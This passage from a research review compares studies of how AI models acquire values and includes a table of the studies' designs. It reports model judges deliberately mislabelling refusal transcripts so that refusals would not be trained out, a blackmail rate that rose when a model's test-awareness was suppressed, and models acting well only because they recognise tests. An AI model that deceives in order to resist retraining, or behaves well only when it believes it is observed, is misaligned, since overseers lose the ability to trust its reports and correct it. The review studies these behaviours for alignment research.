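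The remaining case is directly relevant to feedback because AI models now supply much of it. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether Claude had complied, and the correct answer was always no. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74 percent of the time when told that the correct answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and 3 percent of the time when told the consequences were reversed. Either a stricter definition of compliance or an option to decline greatly reduced the errors, but neither eliminated them in every Claude model.

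In this case, concern about right and wrong carried over to a new situation and led the judge to give a false answer. Values that generalize can therefore still cause trouble if honesty does not generalize with them. Lynch and colleagues did not vary how the models had learned, so we can't tell from their results whether stories, advice or feedback was responsible. The rates are also not a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models.

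Some models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent. OpenAI warns that documents about AI misconduct could make models better at spotting tests, which would make the documents look more effective than they are. A fair comparison of stories and feedback would have to check whether each model recognises the tests.

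### What each study compared

The studies that compared training methods differ in almost every respect, and none compared learning from stories with learning from an equal budget of new human judgments.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Documents or example answers | Starting model and subject | New questions about animal welfare |
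| Kutasov and colleagues, on examples | Good behaviour with or without reasons, or advice to users | Starting model | Three honeypots and a broader automated assessment |
| Kutasov and colleagues, on documents | Constitution documents, with or without added stories | Later training on general conversations | Blackmail and other honeypots |
| Li and colleagues | Documents about a specification, and the number of examples | Starting model and type of examples | Preferences in new areas, and agents facing replacement |
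| OpenAI | Documents about good AIs, bad AIs or neither | Starting model and later training on reasoning | Multiple-choice questions, conversations and agent tasks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Imitation or RLHF | Pretrained model and type of task | News articles and multi-step instructions |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Training method and source of examples | Pretrained models | New subjects for summaries, advice and safety |
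| Chu and colleagues | Imitation or reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Starting model and training rules | Changed rules and unfamiliar images |
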